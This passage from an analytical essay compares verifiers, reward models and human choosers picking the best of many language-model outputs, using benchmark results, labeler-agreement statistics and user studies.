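where r is the average verdict (0 or 1) on the solutions with that answer, N is the number of solutions, M the number of checks on each, N_i the number of solutions with that answer, and α a constant, set to 0.1. The second term penalizes answers with little evidence. With 256 solutions and one check each, an answer that appears once loses 0.28 points, while one that appears 100 times loses less than 0.01. With 64 checks each, the rare answer loses only 0.015, so the verdicts decide.

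DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 256 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and the verifier checked each solution 64 times. Accuracy was 54.2% for single solutions, 70% with voting and 83.3% with the new rule. Coverage was 93.3%, which is three more problems than the new rule got right. Four problems had only one correct solution among the 256. The verifier found it for one problem and missed it for the other three, which all required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model Shi and Jin had started from.

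### Combining many weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 existing reward models and language-model judges instead of training one strong verifier. The system, Weaver, estimates how reliable each verifier is, mostly from how the verifiers agree and disagree, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. With 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 72.2% with voting and 87.7% with Weaver. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, was 91.9%. A simple average of ten highly rated reward models reached only 69.1% accuracy, so the weights seem to matter.

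The table compares several of these results. The last column shows what share of the gap between majority voting and coverage the verifier closed.

| Study | Model that wrote the answers | Task | n | Vote | Verifier | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 200 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH | 200 | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 20% |
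| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Spatial puzzles | 200 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 95.6% | 21% |
| Shi and Jin | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2025 | 256 | 70% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 57% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 100 | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 67% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | 100 | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 74% |

The Weaver figures may be too optimistic. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe grouping questions by the observed share of correct answers and fitting the system separately to each group. A user with new questions would not know that share. Iyengar later used Weaver's published scores to select among answers from the slightly older Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, accuracy was 86% to 93% for n from 4 to 64, close to the original result. On a larger set of GPQA questions, accuracy was about 43%, lower than the 46% to 49%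 achieved with a single verdict per answer from a randomly chosen judge. The model and questions differ from the original test, but a drop this large suggests that the original GPQA result doesn't generalize easily.

Coverage is also hard for a verifier to match on GPQA, because lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions and come without good reasoning that the verifier could recognise.

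### Results from 2026

Newer studies differ on how much a learned verifier adds to voting. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a verifier that reads the solving model's internal states and weights each vote by its confidence. With 128 samples, the weighted vote scored 7.9 points higher than plain voting for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 and 7.8 points higher for DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2025.

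*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an average accuracy across five tasks of 55.5% for plain voting with 25 samples and 55.0% for voting weighted by a verifier. The verifier raised accuracy on the OlympiadBench mathematics problems from 38.5% to 40.0% but lowered it on the CsQA question set from 47.8% to 43.6%.

Large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average like this. In the GSM8K experiment with 32 samples, the learned verifier was right on 76.5% of the mixed problems and the vote on about 75%. Where most samples were correct, the verifier was right 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. The overall figures imply that where correct samples were a minority, the verifier was right about 39% of the time, twice as often as the vote. A verifier is therefore most useful on problems where the model's usual answer is wrong, and it can lower accuracy on others. This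 is a good reason to combine verdicts and votes, as Shi and Jin did.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to train a verifier, without human labels, to locate errors. A model that overlooks a flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan therefore trained a Qwen3-8B verifier to reproduce, without seeing the correct solution, the feedback it would have given if it had seen it. On hard mathematics problems, solutions accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct as those accepted by the untrained one, when both accepted the same share of solutions.

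The main experiments used the feedback to revise a solution over up to 20 rounds. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising while accuracy stalled, which resembles overoptimization in best-of-n. Wu and Raghunathan tested three versions of the solving model, and the trained verifier also improved best-of-n for all three. For two of them, revising one solution worked better than choosing among independent solutions with the same amount of computation. The exception was the version that had been trained only to get its first attempt right, using reinforcement learning.

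### Predicting where accuracy will level off

A small test with known answers can help predict the accuracy of a system with a fallible verifier, which a coverage curve can't do. Iyengar estimates problem difficulty and the verifier's error rates from this test and puts them into the formula for the ceiling. For MATH and CodeContests with a simulated verifier, 32 samples per problem were enough to predict accuracy up to n = 8,192 with an average error of 1.9 points. A power law fitted to the same samples kept rising past the ceiling and was off by 7.6 points.

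The advantage was much smaller with real program tests on CodeContests, where the errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points. When the program picked the highest-scoring fix to SWE-bench issues, up to n = 16, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3. Predictions are harder in that case because accuracy depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

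## How much can one person add by choosing among k outputs?

A person who picks one of several outputs is selecting as a reward model does, so the correlation rule applies to people too. The gain, in standard deviations of quality, is the correlation between the person's judgments and true quality, multiplied by m(k). For four outputs, m(4) is 1.03. The correlation is harder to find, but data on how often people agree with each other give an estimate.

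### From agreement to correlation

Suppose two labelers compare the same two summaries of a post. Each labeler has a difference in impression between the summaries, which is positive if the first seems better. If the two labelers' differences are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they prefer the same summary with probability

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation ρ can be represented as the positions of one random point along two axes that meet at an angle of arccos ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The labelers disagree when one position is positive and the other negative. This happens in two wedges that together cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so they disagree with that probability. The labelers agree half the time when ρ = 0 and always when ρ = 1.

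Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries that one model wrote of the same text, which is the kind of comparison a person choosing among k outputs makes. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the correlation rule to a choice among four outputs.

| Model that wrote the summaries | Agreement between labelers | ρ | Gain in another labeler's eyes | Gain in shared quality |
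|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 68.6% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 6.7 billion, supervised | 70.8% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 6.7 billion, supervised, news articles | 66.9% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 6.7 billion, trained with human feedback | 60.4% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Both gains are in standard deviations. The first is how much better a second labeler finds the chosen summary than a random summary. The second assumes that each labeler's impression is a shared quality plus personal noise, with the same amount of noise for every labeler. Each labeler's correlation with the shared quality is then √ρ, or 0.74 in the first row.

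The second gain is larger because the other labeler's noise no longer reduces it. Neither figure is exact for people who choose for themselves, because their gain depends on why labelers disagree. By their own standards, they gain 0.76 if labelers disagree only because they make mistakes, and the full 1.03 if the only cause is stable differences in taste.

Sampling error matters most in the last row. Its agreement rate has a standard error of 5.9 points, so correlations from 0.14 to 0.49 are within one standard error. For the first row, the corresponding range is 0.51 to 0.60.

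Two other measurements roughly support the model. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77.7% of the pairs in the first row, which implies that a labeler's pick among four would gain 0.79 as judged by a researcher, close to the 0.76 calculated for shared quality. The researchers were an imperfect standard, though, because they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on another set of comparisons. In the data used to train the reward models, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The normal model predicts that a majority of three such labelers would agree with another judge about 75% of the time. Measured agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for one labeler to 77% for a majority of three.

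### More options or more choosers

The next table extends the first row to other values of k, assuming that the chooser's judgment stays equally good.

| k | Gain in another labeler's eyes | Gain in shared quality | Gain with perfect judgment | How often another labeler prefers the pick to a random output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 66% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 72% |
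| 16 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 1.77 | 77% |
| 32 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 2.07 | 80% |

A person choosing among four outputs gets about three quarters of the gain that perfect judgment would give. Doubling the person's gain takes about 32 outputs, which is eight times as much reading. If the person starts to skim and the correlation between their judgments and output quality halves, the extra 28 outputs add nothing.

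Another way to use the reading time is to add choosers. If three labelers rated all four summaries and took the one with the highest average, their correlation with shared quality would rise from 0.74 to 0.89, and the gain from 0.76 to 0.91. One labeler could get the same gain from about six summaries, which takes six readings instead of twelve. With 32 options, the two approaches need about the same number of readings for the same gain. A lone chooser is therefore usually better off looking at a few more options before asking for a second opinion, at least when the aim is to raise average quality rather than to catch a serious mistake.

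A person choosing among four answers can gain about as much as an older reward model choosing among 64. WebGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, which gives ρ = 0.66 and a gain of 0.68 for a pick among four. The reward model, with an implied correlation of 0.28, gained 0.66 from a pick among 64. The person's figure is probably somewhat too high, because the labelers' agreement was measured on answers from mixed sources, which are easier to tell apart than answers from one model. The person is also slow, taking half an hour for a knockout among four answers at ten minutes per comparison.

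### Close calls

Average agreement hides large differences between pairs. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe two pairs from the same set of summaries, one where the votes split 11 to 11 and one where they split 22 to 0. They argue that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two texts. In the advertising study by Turner-Smith and colleagues, the majority of annotators agreed with the scorer on 92% of all pairs, and on 96% of pairs whose predicted scores differed by more than 1.5 points.

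If output quality is normally distributed, the average gap between the best and second-best outputs shrinks from 0.73 standard deviations for k = 4 to 0.48 for k = 16 and 0.36 for k = 100. As k grows, a person will therefore miss the best output more often but lose less quality with each miss. The correlation rule already accounts for both effects.

*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas with AI, suggests discarding weak candidates instead of looking for the best one. It argues that comparisons are more accurate when the gap in quality is larger. If the gap between the worst candidate kept and the best one discarded is larger than the gap between the top two, screening is more reliable than picking a winner.

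That condition is less common than it may seem. Among four draws from a normal distribution, the average gap is 0.73 standard deviations between the top two, 0.59 between the middle two and 0.73 between the bottom two, so dropping the worse half means separating closer options than finding the best does. Screening has the advantage when most options are about equally good and a few are clearly bad. But it leaves several candidates, so someone still has to choose one or develop them further.

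### Bits and value

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a choice among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the standard behind the choice. A choice among four therefore conveys at most 2 bits, and fewer if an observer could have guessed which candidate the person would choose. A person who also gives scores or comments can convey more, because the limit covers only the choice itself.

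The KL divergence of best-of-4 is smaller, at 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, because weaker outputs can still win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a third measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and count how many times 1 must be halved to reach that share. An outcome in the top eighth scores 3 bits. If the reference policy supplies the probabilities, the best of k outputs averages

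(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / log 2

bits, where log is the natural logarithm. This is 3.0 bits for k = 4. A single random output already averages 1.44 bits, because it sometimes happens to be good, so the choice itself adds about 1.6.

| k | Most bits the choice can carry | KL divergence, in bits | Yudkowsky's measure, average | Expected maximum m(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
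| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 3.25 |

The table scores each pick by the chooser's own ranking. A pick among four averages only about 2.2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure if we score it by another labeler's ranking that correlates with the chooser's at ρ = 0.55.

None of the three bit measures shows how much the choice is worth. Going from 4 to 64 options triples the maximum information from 2 bits to 6, but raises the expected maximum only from 1.03 to 2.34. The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so achieving the second best of eight counts as 2 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the third.

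Suppose four drafts of a letter are worth 70, 71, 72 and 73 points to the sender. Choosing the best instead of a random one adds 1.5 points on average. If the drafts are worth 10, 20, 30 and 90, the same choice adds 52.5. In both cases, the choice gives at most 2 bits of information.

### When a pick is worth much more

Choosing among k outputs can make any given output at most k times as likely. If outputs can't have negative value, choosing among four can at most quadruple the average value. The gain comes close to that limit when success is rare and easy to recognise. Suppose one program in 100 makes a fix worth $1,000, the others do nothing, and the programmer can easily tell which ones work. A random program is then worth $10 on average, and the programmer's choice among four is worth about $39.

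The gain is only 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 when quality is normally distributed, but someone deciding whether to look at four programs cares about the extra $29.

If a fifth of the programs work, a programmer who can tell which ones work will find a working one among four 59% of the time, compared with 20% for a single program. Wrongly accepting broken programs limits a human checker's success rate just as it limits a machine verifier's.

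A person can sometimes do better than the best single output by combining parts of several, provided the parts still fit together. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of how programmers use the code assistant GitHub Copilot, some participants took pieces of code from several suggestions. If an output has two equally important parts whose qualities are independent, taking the best version of each part from four drafts gains 1.46 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for taking the best whole draft.

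### When a pick is worth less

A person can add little by choosing among similar outputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives an example that uses automated scorers instead of a person. The researchers trained the scorers to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one answer from each model, the scorers would rank them correctly 83% of the time for answers aimed at adults and 91% for answers aimed at children. Using the scorers to pick the best of 16 answers from the smaller model brought only a modest benefit, and the researchers thought the answers' low diversity was a likely reason.

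When outputs are more similar, a person whose judgment has a fixed amount of noise gains less from choosing, both because the outputs differ less in quality and because the noise hides more of the remaining difference. In the case with ρ = 0.55, halving the spread of shared quality would lower agreement between labelers from 69% to 58% and reduce the gain from picking among four outputs by two thirds. The smaller spread alone would reduce it by half.

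This may explain why labelers agreed less about summaries from the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with human feedback. If labelers' judgments were as noisy as they were for the supervised model of the same size, the spread in the quality labelers agree on was 45% smaller, and one labeler's pick among four summaries gained 60% less. But finer differences may also be harder to judge for other reasons, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from agreement rates alone.

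The spread in quality also determines whether choosing carefully is worth the time. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have an average quality of 0.74 and the best has 0.90, so choosing can add at most 0.16. A person who gets three quarters of that gain would raise quality to 0.86.

Choosing among outputs can make results worse when errors are persuasive, which is a form of overoptimization with a person as the scorer. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a confident false claim that makes them more appealing than any honest answer. A person who picks the most appealing of four answers will pick one with the false claim 34% of the time. With 16 answers, this rises to 81%.

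Code may be especially prone to errors that people miss. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), a paper on designing software that helps users notice AI mistakes, warns that developers may accept code that looks plausible at a glance and can miss bugs even when they look closely. Running the programs on tests might solve this problem, but showing a developer four plausible programs does not.

The fairest comparison is between a person and a machine that can read far more options. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) analyses this trade-off between accuracy and the number of options in a mathematical model of finding a compatible person, based on many characteristics. The searcher either meets two candidates and judges them accurately, or lets an AI system choose from 10,000 with some error. The AI search finds a much closer match with up to ten characteristics, but meeting two people works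 better with 150 or more.

A perfect judge choosing between two options gains 0.56 standard deviations on average, while the expected maximum of 10,000 is 3.85. Under the correlation rule, the machine's choice from 10,000 is worse on average than the judge's choice from two only if the machine's scores have a correlation below 0.15 with true quality. The scorers discussed above had correlations of nearly 0.3 within a prompt, so this result seems unlikely for ordinary text unless the quality that matters is very personal or the scorer becomes unreliable among the outputs it ranks highest.

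### One pick or several in a row

A person can also choose one of four drafts, ask for four variations on it, and repeat. In five rounds, the person reads 20 drafts and supplies at most 10 bits of information, as many as in one pick among 1,024. If each round adds 1.03 standard deviations, five rounds gain 5.1, while one pick among 1,024 gains 3.2. With the labelers' correlation of 0.74, the gains fall to 3.8 and 2.4.

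*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth about finding skilled collaborators, explains that each further bit of selection doubles the number of candidates to search. The number of candidates needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of independent skills required, while the effort of training one person grows only linearly.

Suppose a text needs ten independent features, and each draft has each feature with probability one half. A person would need 1,024 drafts on average to find one with all ten. Suppose the person instead adds one feature at a time, choosing in each round among four variations that keep the features already found. Each round has a 15 in 16 chance of success, so getting all ten takes about 43 drafts on average.

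Both calculations assume that variations keep what the person has already gained and differ from each other as much as the first drafts did. If either assumption fails, the advantage shrinks quickly.

| What happens in each new round | Gain after five picks among four |
|---|---|
| Drafts keep the full gain and vary as much as before | 5.1 |
| Drafts keep the full gain, but their spread halves every round | 2.0 |
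| Drafts vary as much as before, but keep only half of the gain so far | 2.0 |
| Drafts keep none of the gain | 1.0 |

A single pick among 20 drafts requires the same amount of reading and gains 1.87, so the middle two cases are hardly better than showing all the drafts at once. For the rounds together to match one pick among 1,024, each round must keep about 77% of the previous round's spread, with no loss of earlier gains.

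One reason to expect some loss is that a random change to an excellent draft will more often make it worse than better. The model may also produce four nearly identical drafts when asked for small variations, or discard what the person liked when asked for large ones.

Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) tested a sequence of picks in *TextBO*, using language models in place of people. For each of eight invented products, they generated 64 advertisements and started their method from the worst five. In each of ten rounds, the method edited the prompt behind each advertisement five times in a row. For every edit, a language model proposed five changes and chose the most promising result. The method then tested the final version on 200 simulated consumers and kept it only if its score had improved.

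By the third round, the average score had passed the best score among the original 64. The scores stopped rising by about the eighth round.

The picks probably account for only a small part of the gain. A comparison method, GEPA, made one edit at a time without choosing among five, and it also passed the best of 64 by the third round. After ten rounds, GEPA had improved the starting advertisements by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the full method. Both methods gave the editing model a summary of what had worked before. Such guided edits can improve an advertisement on average, unlike the random variations in the calculation above.

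The remaining 0.07 points can't be attributed to the picks alone, because the full method also made five edits per round instead of one. The full method's three rounds required 375 new advertisements, compared with about 15 for GEPA. The simulated consumers and the choosing model were both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have helped the choices match the scores. In a second test, with GPT-5 as the chooser and Gemini as the judge, the full method again outscored the best of 64 by the third round.

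In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay about making illustrations with the image generator Midjourney, Gwern estimates how much information a person's choices add. For one illustration, five to ten rounds of choosing among four images contributed less than 20 bits. The eight-word prompt also contributed less than 20 bits, and all the decisions together contributed less than 65. Gwern concludes that a perfect model could produce the intended image from fewer than 30 picks among four images.

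These figures are Gwern's estimates of upper limits, and they concern how precisely someone specifies an image, not how good the image is. But if eight words can carry as much information as ten picks among four, telling the model what is wrong with a draft may help more than choosing again. Gwern also considers many actual picks wasted, because people use them only to reject images with obvious faults such as mangled hands.

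### What happens when people choose

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) ran the clearest experiment that varies k, in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*. They asked 156 people to write four short emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on screen at a time. To generate the suggestions, which were up to four words long, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on business emails.

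| Suggestions shown | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which the writer accepted a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that the writer then edited | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Time to choose a phrase, in seconds | – | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Time to write the email, in seconds | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |

More suggestions helped people find a phrase they wanted, and they edited their choices less. But if each suggestion had an independent 10% chance of being acceptable, people would have accepted one from 27% of the lists of three and 47% of the lists of six. The measured rates were lower, matching what 1.5 independent suggestions would give for the lists of three and 2 for the lists of six.

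This shortfall could have several causes. The program listed the phrases with the highest probability under the model, which tend to resemble each other, instead of drawing phrases independently. It also listed them in order of probability, so later ones may have been worse. And writers may not have read the whole list. With six suggestions, they selected the first one 5.8% of the time and the last one 1.6% of the time, but because of the ordering, we can't tell how much of this difference was due to inattention.

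Writing with six suggestions also took 59 seconds longer than with one. Three suggestions were "just right" for 62% of people, compared with 44% for six and 34% for one. Non-native English speakers benefited more from longer lists than native speakers did. Buschek and colleagues measured acceptance, editing and time, but not the quality of the finished emails, so we can't tell from their results how much better the chosen phrases were than a random one, or how much worse than the best one.

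*Grounded Copilot* describes how programmers choose among code suggestions but does not measure how much they gain by choosing. Some preferred a pane with many suggestions to a single suggestion in the text. Some assumed that the pane listed the suggestion closest to what they wanted first, which the researchers describe as anchoring. Participants also trusted a pattern more if it appeared in several suggestions, which amounts to an informal majority vote and can mislead as majority voting does.

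*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Kobis and Mossink, 2020) indirectly compares chosen and random outputs by testing whether readers can tell human poems from poems by GPT-2. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers selected the AI poems themselves in one condition and sampled them at random in another. Readers could tell that the random poems were AI-written, but could not reliably do so for the selected ones.

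A small difference in detection rates can produce success in one condition and failure in the other, so this result doesn't by itself show that human choice has a large effect. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry that reviews this work, describes the differences in both detection and quality ratings as small. It also describes an experiment in which readers rated AI haiku made with human intervention as more beautiful than either human haiku or AI haiku made without it. Human intervention can include more than choosing, so the gain can't be attributed to selection alone.

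Later models could pass this kind of test without a person choosing among their outputs. *GPT Poetry* describes an experiment that used the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten poets, regardless of quality. Readers still could not tell them from the poets' own work, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty (Hedrih, 2025, *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*). Once random outputs pass as human, a detection test can't measure how much choosing adds. Readers would have to compare the chosen poem directly with a random one.

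None of these studies of code, phrases or poems measured how the quality of a person's pick rises with k. The evidence above on ideas and images comes from theory, automated choosers and one writer's estimates. The figures of 0.57 and 0.76 standard deviations for a pick among four are therefore predictions based on how often labelers agree. The figures for larger k also assume that people read the thirtieth option as carefully as the first.
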